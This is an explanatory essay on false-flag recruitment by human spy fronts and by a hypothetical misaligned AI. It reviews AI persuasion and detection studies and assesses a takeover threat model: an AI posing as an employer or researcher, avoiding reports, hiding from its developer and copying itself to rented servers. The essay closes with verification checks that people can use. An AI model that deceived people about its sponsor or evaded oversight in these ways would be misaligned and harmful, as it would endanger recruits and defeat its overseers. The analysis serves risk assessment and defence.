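The donation result is the more relevant one because real people gave something up at an AI system's request, whereas people may give up nothing by reporting an opinion in a survey. Still, the study measured persuasion, and the experimenters had set the systems to persuade. A donor who hears a good argument for a real charity has not been recruited under a false flag, and giving to charity is very different from handing over an employer's documents.

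In an earlier and much larger experiment, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in Science in 2025, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The methods that made the models more persuasive, such as further training for persuasion and instructions to pack in facts, also tended to make their claims less accurate. The models did not use a false identity. An operator who selects a system only for how well it persuades people may therefore get one that makes more false claims, even without asking for them.

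Researchers at the University of Zurich tested false identities and got into trouble for it. From late 2024 they had AI systems post more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit forum whose members invite others to change their minds. Some comments claimed to come from a victim of sexual violence, a trauma counsellor or a Black man with particular views on racial politics. The members did not know they were in an experiment. According to a draft paper, they credited the AI comments with changing their minds several times as often as they credited a typical human's comments.

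The researchers decided to hide the AI's involvement, and said that a person had checked each comment before it was posted. Their instructions falsely told the model that the forum's members had consented. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained, the researchers agreed not to publish, so the results have not gone through scientific review. The forum is also an easy place to persuade people, because it is for those who want to hear opposing arguments.

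### Whether people notice

A false identity would fail early if people could reliably recognise an AI. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people chatted by text for five minutes with a human and a model at once, then said which was the human. They took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had instructed it to play a shy young person familiar with internet slang, and 36 per cent of the time without those instructions.

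So the persona the researchers supplied accounted for most of the difference. The experiment does not establish whether a model left to itself can pass for a human, because the version without the persona had no description of whom to imitate, and an agent could presumably write one for itself. It also did not measure compliance, since nobody in the experiment asked the participants to do anything.

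Voices are similarly hard to judge. Barrington and colleagues (2025) played people recordings of real speakers and AI copies of their voices. Listeners judged a copy to be the same person as the original about 80 per cent of the time, and correctly identified a voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time. Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 studies of whether people can recognise AI-made text, images, audio and video. Accuracy was about 56 per cent overall and about 57 per cent for video, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Those studies tested older generators, and there is little reason to expect people to do better against current ones.

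In all these experiments, people chose the false identity or the copied voice, and the participants knew some of what they saw or heard might be artificial. A job applicant on a call has no such warning, so laboratory results probably overstate how often she would notice. But a five-minute chat gives a suspicious person less evidence than weeks of correspondence about work she understands.

People outside the laboratory have complied with impostors who used faked faces. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his chief financial officer and other colleagues, which fraudsters had made from existing footage. The police said the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance, so the figures on the screen were not really conversing with him. Software that swaps faces in live video, of the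 kind the Nimbus Hub user wanted, would make a real conversation possible.

Recognising an AI would not tell the applicant whom she was working for, either. Honest companies now use chatbots to sort applications and arrange interviews, so dealing with one is weak evidence of a hidden sponsor. The researchers in Latin America apparently dealt with real people using false names, so being able to spot artificial voices would not have helped them.

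## The argument that an AI could recruit people under a false flag

A job applicant who learns that a chatbot has been writing to her will normally assume that a company runs it, and in nearly every known case she would be right. Some AI safety researchers worry that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could invent a company because it needs her help. She would then be working for the AI itself, with no person behind it.

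*Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes an AI that needs one person to do some laboratory work and looks for somebody who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story". Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American researcher and one of the best-known people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He returned to the example in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where the person who does the work has "no idea they're dealing with an AGI", an AI with abilities at least as general as a human's. He presented the plan as a lower bound that a more capable system could presumably improve on.

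Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave people a larger role in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. In it, AIs no cleverer than people win human allies through manipulation, deception, threats and sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. The allies rent servers and acquire property for the AIs. Karnofsky left aside whether AIs would ever want to do this, a question that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) acknowledges is still controversial. The false-flag argument also assumes a hostile AI.

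Both writers mention deceived helpers as one detail in a larger story. As an argument in its own right, the idea depends on five claims:

1. A misaligned AI would need people, either to do physical things or to get into places it could not reach.
2. It could pass for an employer, a researcher or a government.
3. People would do for that sponsor what they would refuse to do for an AI.
4. What they did would add up to something dangerous.
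5. Nobody would stop it in time.

If each claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true and the claims are independent, the whole argument has about a one-in-three chance. But the claims are not really independent, since a more capable AI would make several of them more likely at once. The danger may also remain even if people turn out to be quite willing to work for an AI.

### What it would need people for

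Software can't carry a parcel or turn a key, but a person can be sent to do such tasks. Suggested errands on the site RentAHuman include inspecting a shopfront, collecting a package and documenting an event.

An AI that wanted only money and computing power might not need false-flag recruits. Karnofsky points out that customers rarely have to appear in person to rent time on a server, so an AI could impersonate one. Robots might do the physical work. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that today's robots are limited more by poor software than by poor hardware, and that a capable AI could supply better software. Companies might even put AIs in charge of fleets of robots without being prompted.

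These are good reasons to think that the need for human hands will shrink, but an AI could also use people for their legal identities and their jobs. In Karnofsky's scenario, the building that houses the AIs' servers officially belongs to a human ally, so the authorities may find it very hard to detect. A robot couldn't be the building's legal owner, and it couldn't take the place of a laboratory employee whom the guard knows. An AI that wanted something from inside that laboratory would probably still look for a person who worked there, even if robots were common.

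The claim seems right for an AI that needs anything physical in the next few years, and weaker for one that could operate entirely on rented servers. If robots make human help unnecessary, false-flag recruitment will matter less, but only because the AI will be able to act without anyone's consent.

### Employer, researcher or government

People expect different proof from an employer, a researcher and a government official, so an AI would find some poses easier than others.

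Job applicants expect to prove themselves to the employer, so they send their work history to firms that may have shown them nothing but a website. Dickson Yeo collected 400 résumés this way under another company's name. Applicants insist on proof from the employer only later, when they expect to be paid. An impostor who wants a second piece of work therefore needs an account that can send money, and the account provider may ask for somebody's passport. This makes posing as an employer easy at first but harder to keep up, and it suits only requests that a business might plausibly make.

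People often help researchers for free, so a recruiter posing as a researcher can put off the question of payment. But a careful person expects a university email address, earlier publications and, for a study of human beings, approval from an ethics committee. She can check most of this publicly and write to the professor whose name is on the letter. An invented institute avoids that check, and the Latin Americans who worked for a Russian front evidently accepted one. The pose has an unusual advantage for an AI, because a scientist who doubts a stranger will probably ask about their shared subject, and language models can discuss most subjects fluently. Paperwork is the weak point. A technician in a university laboratory expects an order form, a safety assessment and a supervisor who has heard of the project, so Yudkowsky's helper would face fewer questions if he worked alone.

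People who claim to be officials ought to face the strictest checks, because officials can demand the most. But several people in the documented cases accepted very little proof. Stewart Nozette sold secrets on the basis of a telephone call, a lunch and a post office box, and Russian pensioners set fires after seeing forged identity papers on their phones. Jonathan Toebbe asked for a signal inside a foreign government's building, which an AI could arrange only if it had already recruited or deceived somebody there. An AI could forge a summons or imitate an officer's voice, but it couldn't meet a recruit in person.

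Posing as an employer therefore seems best for getting small favours from strangers, and posing as an official for getting a great deal from a few who are frightened or patriotic. An AI posing as a researcher can make odder requests than one posing as an employer, but the people it asks are better at noticing mistakes.

Whatever false identity an AI chose, it would have to keep its story consistent, because each message adds names and dates that later messages must match. The agents in the AI Village experiment had trouble with much simpler tasks, sending emails to addresses they had made up. But a cover can last despite obvious flaws. The human operators of Foresight and Strategy listed John Doe as chief executive and kept advertising for years. In the British government's test, one agent ran several invented identities at once, although the software maintainer still refused.

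The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book mentions a language model that drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. They evidently acted on a machine's false claim without checking it. But going to see a parade takes an evening at most, and nobody had to keep up the story afterward. No published case shows an AI maintaining a fake employer for weeks, paying its recruits and receiving useful work, all without human help.

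### Whether it could simply hire people openly

An AI might have no reason to pose as anybody if people would work for it anyway. RentAHuman, whose website advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire, offers some support for this view. The figure is the company's own, and Futurism's *Meat Space* found in the site's first week that it claimed over 73,000 people but showed only 83 profiles. Still, if only a tenth of the 787,000 profiles are real, tens of thousands of people don't mind taking instructions from software.

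The site offers less work than one would expect from these numbers. An investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Is RentAHuman the Future of Labor?*, reported that agents had posted fewer than 12,000 tasks when journalists first looked into the site. In a sample of 303 postings, the median payment was about $25, and only about 32 per cent had come directly from software rather than a person. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* calls the site probably a gimmick and describes an agent that offered $100 to anyone who would hold up a sign. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, described the site's success as "symbolic for now". His article shows a man in central Budapest with a sign saying that an AI had hired him.

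Holding that sign was legal and rather funny, and the man could tell his friends about it. Futurism describes the agents on the site as "ostensibly" working for humans, so a worker there can assume that a person or company wants the job done and will take responsibility for it. The site shows that many people would accept an AI as a boss, but it shows much less about whether they would agree to serve an AI with no person or company behind it.

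Experiments on cooperation between people and AI have had mixed results. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which people cooperated less with autonomous agents than with other people, and a later one that confirmed the result. But according to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation, and rewards and punishments can reduce people's bias against partners they believe are machines. This suggests an AI could overcome some of that bias by paying people. Neither review reports what happens when people are asked for their employer's documents.

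Some people might help an AI because it is an AI. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, many of them demanded it back. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement cites the episode as a sign of what an AI could do if it were actually trying to win supporters, and lists "even just asking" among the ways an AI could get help. Petitioning a company to restore a product is much less drastic than breaking the law for it. But an AI that used a false flag with a devoted user would be hiding that user's strongest reason to help.

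An AI can openly say that it is an AI and still recruit under a false flag. Anna Berg's invented shipping consultancy could write to the retired naval officer through what it called an automated assistant. He would know he was dealing with an AI but still be wrong about the sponsor, and the admission would not alarm him, since honest firms use chatbots too. The real alternative to a false flag is therefore an AI that tells people it works for nobody but itself, and there is no existing market where we could observe how they would respond. Most would probably collect a parcel for a company's chatbot, but many would hesitate if they learned that no person or company would ever own the parcel.

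People's willingness to knowingly help an AI must depend heavily on the act. An official who would lose his pension for helping a foreign state would hardly feel safer helping an AI, but a man who would kill an officer for $100,000 may not care who pays him. If people would knowingly do the act for an AI, it doesn't need a false flag. That doesn't reduce the danger, because the AI can then get help more easily.

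An AI would still have a reason to lie about who the recruits would be working for. Someone who turns down a job with an ordinary consultancy soon forgets about it, while someone who turns down an AI that wants its own warehouse is likely to tell many people. Hiding the sponsor may matter more for preventing people who refuse from talking about the offer than for persuading others to accept.

### How harmless acts might add up

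Karnofsky's and Yudkowsky's scenarios differ on how small favours become dangerous. In Karnofsky's, ordinary business is enough. He assumes that training the first AI as capable as a human takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the computers that trained the AI could run some 300 million copies of it for a year. On these assumptions, a fairly modest building full of servers would hold a very large workforce, and a recruit who thought she was leasing the building for a trading firm would have housed that workforce.

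The lease is easy to disguise, but the purchases of chips and electricity are harder to hide because somebody has to explain them to suppliers and tax inspectors. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his account leaves out the likely geopolitical setting and the messiness of real events. A government worried about its rivals' computing power would presumably want to know who owned an unexplained hall of servers. But rivalry could also help the AI, because officials might assume that the hall belonged to another country.

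In Yudkowsky's scenario, the danger comes from the AI's scientific knowledge, and the recruit does only the physical work. The supplement suggests that a superintelligent AI might need no more than "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". But an assistant who doesn't know what he is making can't recognise when it has gone wrong, and even experienced scientists who know exactly what they want to make often fail. The AI would have to diagnose each failure from the descriptions and photographs of someone who was misinformed about the goal. Yudkowsky would reply that this underestimates a superintelligence. He may be right, but we can't judge that from what deceived recruits have done so far. This part of the argument depends almost entirely on how capable one expects the AI to be.

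### Two signatures and separate cover stories

A recruiter could also target a place where a single act is dangerous. Many such places have a two-person rule, under which nobody may open the vault, release the payment or handle the weapon alone. One could argue that these rules assume an insider needs a knowing accomplice to break them, and that false flags defeat them because neither person needs to be disloyal.

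The US military's rule for nuclear weapons requires two authorised people, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. The second person must be able to notice what the first is doing wrong, whatever the first one's motives, so the rule also guards against honest mistakes and people who have believed a lie. But the usual reason for confidence in such rules, that two traitors in one team are much rarer than one, doesn't carry over to people who have been deceived.

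Suppose one employee in ten would believe a certain forged order. If two employees judge it independently, it will fool both one time in a hundred. If each is reassured because the other seems convinced, it may fool both nearly one time in ten, and a two-person rule then adds very little. The rule protects best when the second person checks the order with its supposed author through a different channel.

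Giving the two people different stories doesn't solve the impostor's problem. Suppose a bank requires a clerk and her supervisor to approve any large transfer. A caller tells the clerk that the money is for a secret takeover, and tells the supervisor that it will settle an overdue bill. Both see the same form, which can match only one of these stories, and either may mention the transfer to the other. Separate cover stories work when recruits never meet, as when each writes a paper for a different fake consultancy, but a two-person rule has both people review the same request.

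A more promising trick is to fake the second opinion, as the fake colleagues did on the Arup video call and the invented contributors did in the software project. This works where people check informally that others agree, but not where a rule names the second person and requires that person to act.

The more of the danger a person can see, the harder it is for a cover story to make a critical act look innocent. A plant operator knows what her valve does, so the story would have to give her and her colleague the same good reason to open it.

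The claim that deceived people could do something dangerous is therefore weakest for guarded sites, which are the targets that come to mind first. It is stronger for acts that look harmless to everyone who sees them and don't require a second person's approval, such as signing a lease or collecting a parcel. But those acts are dangerous only if the AI can use them to cause harm.

### Four hundred approaches and one report

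An AI that recruits strangers has to approach them, and any one of them might go to the police. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose an AI approaches 400 people, the same number as Yeo's résumés, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.99^400, or about 2 per cent. If each person's chance of reporting it is 0.1 per cent, the chance that nobody does is 0.999^400, or about 67 per cent. The chance that nobody reports it is 50 per cent when each person's chance of doing so is about 1 in 580.

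Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Some targets of the thirteen sites seized in June 2026 came forward, and the congressional staff member told his supervisors about Nimbus Hub, but no agency has published how many people stayed silent. The reporting rate would also vary with the request, since an offer of paid analysis seems less worth reporting than a request to carry a package into an airport.

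An AI's ability to write to enormous numbers of people is partly a handicap, because each approach adds to the risk of a report. If 0.1 per cent of the people approached report it, the AI has a two-in-three chance of avoiding any report after 400 approaches, but only about a 2 per cent chance after 4,000. A cautious AI would choose its targets carefully and write to few of them, which would leave it with fewer recruits and more reason to get as much as possible from each.

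Assuming that people decide independently whether to report may make the AI look easier to catch than it is. Suppose half of all cover stories are so good that nobody reports them, and each person who hears one of the others has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. The average chance of a report is still 1 per cent per person. But if the AI tells all 400 people the same story, there is now about a 50 per cent chance that nobody reports it to the police, compared with 2 per cent if people decide independently.

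### Why a report is not a shutdown

An officer who receives a report of an odd job offer has to decide whether it deserves attention, even though a crime may not have happened yet. The officer must then connect the offer with others, find whoever made them and discover who is behind them, and each of these steps can fail. Most of the suspicious consulting sites that a researcher listed in November 2025 were still online months later.

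An AI would also benefit from existing suspicion of others. If it copied the method of earlier Chinese operations, which court papers describe in detail, investigators would reasonably suspect Beijing. They might close the website and lodge a diplomatic protest while the AI kept working. China would deny involvement, and few people would believe the denial.

The claim that nobody would stop the AI in time depends heavily on where it is running. The British government's testers could stop their agents within an hour because they ran them on their own system. If an AI works on its developer's computers, a report that reaches the developer may be nearly enough, since staff can read its conversation records and switch it off. An AI that has copied itself to machines rented in several people's names would be harder to stop. The police would have to find every copy, and the people named on the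 contracts might honestly insist that they ran a trading firm.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, in which people can quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win together. In his scenario, AIs mostly behave well until they can win, and scattered incidents of bad behavior aren't enough to make the world stop using them. The comparison has its limits, since governments have suppressed many revolts that gave warning. People might also be able to switch off AIs one building at a time, which rulers could hardly do to their opponents.

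A reader commenting on *The Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong arguing that AI takeover is a danger, raises a different difficulty. If AIs about as capable as people exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, the superhuman ones will arrive in a very different world from ours. By then, investigators would presumably have capable AIs of their own to search for front companies, and the police would already have dealt with clumsier attempts. The agent that failed to deceive the software maintainer may be an early example of these.

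Yudkowsky answers in *AGI Ruin* that people can learn a lot from weaker systems, but not from a mistake that kills everybody. Methods that catch clumsy attempts may fail against the first AI clever enough to avoid them, and nobody would get another try. This is the main disagreement about the claim, and recruitment cases can't settle it. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, experts disagree about whether people would probably detect a misaligned AI before it was in control. The same paper describes a trap in which people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down. An AI in that position would have a strong reason to hide and perhaps to hurry, and hurrying usually makes a cover story worse.

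### How much the evidence from spies carries over

Spies' records contain almost no evidence about whether an AI would need people or what it could build with their help. Claims about both rest on expectations about robots, computing and science. The evidence that strangers will accept a false sponsor, and do things for it that they would refuse to do for the real one, comes mainly from fronts and impostors with human staff.

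Part of that evidence applies easily to AI recruiters. Whatever persuaded an applicant to send her résumé to a firm with stolen web pages did not depend on whether a human or an AI had stolen them. The same is true of the Russian pensioners and the forged police papers. If people accept thin proof from a human impostor, they will probably accept the same proof from an AI.

An AI would find the recruiters' resources harder to match. Yeo met the Army officer several times and listened to him talk about Afghanistan. The Russian front in Latin America paid salaries month after month. Chinese handlers could be patient because they lived in China, where the FBI couldn't arrest them, and they could lose a website without losing their jobs. An AI with no legal identity would have to earn or steal money, find a way to pay people without attracting attention, and stay hidden from its own developer.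 But it could write to thousands of people in their own languages without needing a salary or sleep or fearing prison.

The Russian phone calls are probably the closest human parallel to what an AI could do. The callers never met their victims and seldom paid them. They needed a voice, some forged documents and a lot of time, all of which an AI can supply. But most of the people they got to set fires were frightened and had no special access.

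## How a person can check whom an offer really serves

People who see through a false employer seldom talk about it in public. Some did for a CNN investigation published in November 2026, which was based partly on interviews with 12 people whom suspicious firms had approached, according to NDTV.

Wes Bryant, an Air Force veteran of Iraq and Afghanistan, worked in a Pentagon office that tried to reduce civilian deaths in military operations. He says he had to resign in 2025 after publicly criticising cuts to the office. Someone claiming to represent a Malaysian think tank called MRDA offered him work, and he wrote a short report on how the Trump administration might treat AUKUS, using only published information. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that he received $1,200 and was then told that the client was dissatisfied and saw room for improvement. Bryant took this as pressure to provide more sensitive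 material.

It is less clear when he learned that the think tank was fake. According to LB.ua's *CNN* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, former colleagues told him afterwards that it did not exist and that its representative was also contacting other Pentagon employees. In Ta Nea's *CNN* (2026), a Greek summary, he checked the organisation's background with colleagues before he replied to the offer. Both may be true, in which case his first check wrongly reassured him.

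A woman calling herself Bianca Yan contacted Andres Loretdemola, a 28-year-old consultant on emerging markets, through LinkedIn and offered him up to $1,000 for reports on Russia and geopolitics. On a video call, she seemed more interested in how well he knew experts at Washington think tanks. This made him suspicious, so he recorded the call and gave the recording to the FBI. The woman had claimed to be a visiting researcher at Boston University and a former employee of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. Neither had any record of her, and LB.ua reports that the university called the affiliation fraudulent.

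According to ICIJ, an international network of investigative reporters, a target named Hung noticed smaller clues in messages from a supposed journalist. Most arrived during office hours in China and Taiwan, and Hung joked that real journalists never have time off. One message contained a link ending in "source=chatgpt.com", and he concluded that a spy was using ChatGPT to research targets. The sender probably copied the link from ChatGPT, but honest reporters do that too, so the link would have meant little without the false identity.

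Bryant and Loretdemola became suspicious because of what the recruiter wanted. A recruiter who wants inside information must eventually ask for it, however good the website is. But CNN could interview only people who had noticed something or had been told, and a recruit who writes three harmless papers and never hears from the firm again may have nothing to notice. Bryant had already delivered a paper by the time he understood, so someone who wants to know before accepting has to check the firm itself.

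### What a register entry proves

A check is useful if passing it requires control of something an impostor doesn't control. Jonathan Toebbe tried such a check when he asked for a signal inside a foreign government's building, but the FBI agents posing as that government turned out to have access to it.

If the retired naval officer whom Anna Berg asked for a paper on container terminals finds her firm in the Dutch company register, he learns that somebody registered a company under that name. He doesn't learn whether Berg works there, because a front can use a real company's name, as Dickson Yeo's did. He also doesn't learn whether the company does any business. RiverMerge, one of the fake consultancies linked to Smiao, was in Colorado's register at the address on its website.

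A missing entry is stronger evidence, because a consultancy that claims offices and partners ought to appear in some corporate directory. FDD (2025) found none of the Foresight Network's firms in the major Asian ones. The officer should also look up the registration number, since a fake site may have copied it from an unrelated charity.

Companies House, the British company register, used to accept directors' names without checking who they were. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity, usually with a photo document, and existing directors were given a year to do the same. The rule also covers people who control a company through shares or votes. An entry now shows that a real person, whom the police can probably find, has accepted responsibility for the company. But a sponsor can still pay someone to be that person, register the company in another country,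 or deceive an honest director about where the money comes from.

The United States has moved the other way. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, most small companies had to report their real owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States and kept the duty only for foreign companies registered to do business there. The change matters little to job applicants, who could never search the reports, but more to investigators. Under the old rule, someone who formed a front company in Colorado in 2024 had to report its real owner or break the law.

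### What a website's history proves

Public records usually show when someone registered a domain and often the owner's country, although most registrars now hide the owner's name. Raw Story's *Mysterious 'academy' honoring Ivy Leaguers looks like a spy op* (2026) describes an honour society that claimed Californian roots and named scholars from Yale, Harvard and Cornell as fellows. The listed owner of its website was in China. A former FBI counterintelligence official told Vanity Fair that the society matched a scheme used by Chinese intelligence, but nobody has shown that it spied on anyone. A listed owner in China can also have an innocent explanation, since a Chinese student in Los Angeles might register a society's website while home in China. Still, the record shows that the society's account of itself was incomplete, and the fellows could reasonably have asked why.

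A recent domain registration date is a reason for caution if the firm claims twenty years' experience. An old date doesn't show that a firm is genuine, because operators can keep using a domain for years or buy an abandoned one. Copied text is easier to find. Searching for a paragraph from one of the Smiao sites might have turned up the original, but a search won't find a source if the front used a language model to write its pages.

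Searching for the firm's name also catches operators who keep using the same one. A former State Department official who was offered money for a paper on Venezuela could have found the firm in published research. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese spies targeted former State official for Venezuela research* (2026) reports that the official spoke out to warn others. Such warnings help until the operators change the firm's name.

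### Asking the named employer

When a recruiter claims to work for a real organisation, the best check is to ask the organisation, using contact details found somewhere other than the recruiter's messages. CNN did this when it contacted Boston University about Yan, and Loretdemola could have done it before the call. The organisation's reply is better evidence than a website or business card, which an impostor can fake.

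A person who calls to check an offer needs to ask whether the named sender made it, because confirming that the sender exists may not be enough. Yan had apparently made up her academic post, so a search of the university's staff list might have exposed her. But *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) describes a July 2026 campaign that used the names of real experts. Hackers posing as Lynne Edwards Parker, a former White House official, and then as the foreign policy expert Heidi Crebo-Rediker invited AI specialists to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee". Those who answered received links to a false login page that collected passwords. A search for either name would have found a distinguished career, so the specialists would have had to ask Parker or Crebo-Rediker directly to learn that she hadn't sent the invitation.

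With an invented firm, there may be nobody independent to call. The American telephone number on RiverMerge's home page was out of service, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported, although one of the firm's advertisements had shown more than 200 applications. Straight Arrow News' *Chinese recruitment network tries to lure laid off federal workers* reports that Reuters tried to trace the firms and met unanswered calls and false addresses. A better-run front would answer its telephone, so the naval officer should ask Berg for the names of two past clients and call those companies through their own switchboards. An honest consultancy with past clients can usually arrange this, but a front would need to have deceived or recruited somebody at each company.

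Calling the organisation a recruiter names is not a reliable check if that organisation is helping the sponsor. Kevin Mallory's recruiter claimed a post at a real Shanghai think tank, and somebody there might have confirmed it, so a call from Mallory would have proved very little.

### Faces, badges and shared contacts

A video interview doesn't prove a recruiter's identity, because software can swap faces during a live call and the person on screen may be a hired actor. Yan agreed to a call with Loretdemola, and her willingness to appear could easily have reassured him. The call was useful because she had to explain what she wanted without time to prepare each answer, and because he kept a recording.

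LinkedIn offers badges to users who prove their identity with a government document or show that they receive email at an employer's address. The identity badge connects an account with a real name but doesn't show whom its holder serves. The workplace badge is good evidence of where the holder works if the address belongs to a known company. If the recruiter's firm is fake and the operators own its domain, the badge would show only that they control an email address there. Operators can also steal or buy an account that already has a badge.

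LinkedIn told CNN that fake accounts and false identities break its rules and that it works to detect state-sponsored abuse. But an operator loses little when a profile is removed. CPO Magazine reports that investigators traced profiles under the names Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen to people suspected of working for China's Ministry of State Security. Knowing those names doesn't protect a reader from fake profiles under other names.

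Shared contacts aren't a reference, though many users treat them as one. Mallory had more than 500 LinkedIn connections when his recruiter wrote, and Giglio notes in *China's Spies Are on the Offensive* that five of them were also connected to the recruiter. Some of the five may have accepted the recruiter's request because they saw that others had. Asking one of them how they know the recruiter would be a much better check than counting them.

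TRT World's *The inside 'job'* quotes an expert named Button, who is suspicious of profiles that show an attractive person, often a woman, with impressive affiliations, few contacts and an immediate offer of a job, a conference or a fee. Bianca Yan fits part of this description, but so do many young researchers with new accounts. A patient operator can also add contacts before writing to anybody.

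### The name on the payment

A recruit can check an employer's claimed identity against the payment, which, unlike the website and interview, involves a bank or payment company standing between the two parties. If a Dutch consultancy has hired the naval officer, the money should come from its account. According to CPO Magazine, recruits received up to $1,000 a report through PayPal, Western Union and cryptocurrency. Some people targeted by the sites the FBI seized came forward because of strange payment methods.

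A payment from a stranger's account is a good reason to stop, but one in the firm's name proves only that it has a bank account, which a sponsor can open once it has formed a real company. Most people also learn who is paying them only after they have handed over the work. Berg's applicant could find out sooner by asking for part of the fee in advance by bank transfer and agreeing to refund it if he withdraws. He should also ask for the client's name. Real clients sometimes want secrecy, but an officer with a clearance can decline to write for a client who won't be named.

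### Help from governments

The National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, now runs Britain's "Think Before You Link" campaign, which began in 2021. The campaign asks people to recognise a false profile, realise the danger, report the profile and remove the contact. An app helps users assess suspicious profiles. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2025), which advises American agencies, listed the campaign as a resource in an April 2025 warning to current and former officials. The US Army followed with a memo to its personnel in November 2025. Yadav's *‘Fake jobs, consulting gigs’* reports that, after the June 2026 seizures, an official advised "extreme caution" towards offers of easy income for vague consulting work.

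This advice is correct, but it reaches people at the wrong time. An employee may attend a briefing in March and receive a friendly message in October, after losing the job. Government Executive (2025) quoted FBI advice to report suspicious postings to the Bureau and to the employer's security officers, but a dismissed government employee no longer has a security officer.

Holden Triplett, who directed counterintelligence at the National Security Council during Trump's first term, proposed that the government offer former employees a free check of any firm they are considering working for. He told CNN that former officials usually can't see the information they would need to check an offer. The government knows about fronts that it hasn't exposed publicly, so its answer could be better than any register search. According to the newspaper 24 Chasa, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence,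 which oversees the American intelligence agencies, responded that it was committed to helping current and former staff understand the risks and know where to seek guidance. The office also pointed to its public warnings. The remarks that the newspaper printed did not address the proposal.

Triplett's service would have to answer carefully. A sponsor could have a recruit submit the name of the sponsor's own front, and would learn from a warning that investigators had found it. If officials kept quiet to protect an investigation, the next applicant might take their silence as approval. Officials could avoid part of the problem by telling applicants only what public records show and whether the firm's stated clients had confirmed its account. This would still save a dismissed analyst several days of work.

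People who have received the same offer can also compare notes. Bryant's colleagues knew that the same representative was writing to other people at the Pentagon, which he couldn't have learned from MRDA's website. Bill Hayton's public question about a Singapore advisory firm led FDD to a wider group of suspicious sites. Confidentiality agreements discourage people from sharing information this way. A reasonable agreement protects the client's information, but an applicant should be wary of one that forbids him to mention that the firm exists.

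### A duty to admit being an AI

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems for direct contact with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and companies that break it can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect, with a grace period of some months for systems already on the market.

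The duty would not have exposed most of the recruiters in the known cases. The people behind Nimbus Hub had ChatGPT draft emails, but a person would have sent them, so the recipient was not in direct contact with an AI. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which might cover a recruiting program that an intelligence service built for itself. And a fine is unlikely to deter an operator who already pays officials through stolen identities.

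Even full compliance would leave the sponsor hidden, since an openly automated assistant can still lie about its client.

Governments can enforce laws against the company that supplies the model. If a provider trains its chatbot to admit being an AI, an operator who rents it and wants to hide that must get around the training or run another model on his own computer. This would help against careless operators, but probably least against a misaligned AI, because some of the training has already failed on an AI that is deceiving its developer. If the AI had copied itself to rented servers, no provider could fix it.

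A rule that chatbots must identify themselves might help an impostor, because people used to this may take silence as a sign that they are talking to a human. But a networking site could close an undisclosed bot's account without proving who sponsors it, just as prosecutors can use bribery charges without proving that a recruiter works for China.

### Checks against an AI recruiter

Some checks work equally well whether a person or an AI makes the offer. Boston University's records would have exposed Bianca Yan even if a program had invented her. A recruit can also refuse to discuss his old ship's repairs with any client, or ask former colleagues whether they have had the same message. An AI could weaken this last check by inventing a different firm for every recipient, which would be tedious for a human recruiter.

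Identity checks might work better against an AI acting alone than against a state. A government has thousands of citizens with passports who can serve as directors or open bank accounts. An AI would have to steal an identity or persuade a person to lend one, and that person could become a witness. Paying the recruit would be similarly hard for an AI, although it could use cryptocurrency if the recruit accepted it.

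Looking for mistakes in the English or for a copied photo will become less useful against both human and AI recruiters. Meeting in person is a stronger check on an AI, but the AI could hire somebody to attend, and that person might believe he represented a Rotterdam consultancy. A meeting does not protect against a human recruiter, as Yeo's friendship with the Army officer shows.

### What the checks cost honest firms

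Many honest consultancies look suspicious. The owner may work alone from a flat, have a two-month-old website and take payment through PayPal. A Singapore firm that pays American experts for reports may have an ordinary Asian client, though Yeo's claim to have one was false.

Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that five in every 1,000 firms offering paid research to former officials are fronts. A quick look at the website and telephone number catches four of the five, but also makes 10 per cent of the 995 honest firms, about 100, look bad. A firm that fails this check has only about a 4 per cent chance of being a front. Suppose that asking past clients also catches four fronts, but only 1 per cent of honest firms fail. The applicant then wrongly suspects about ten firms, and a firm that fails has a nearly 30 per cent chance of being a front.

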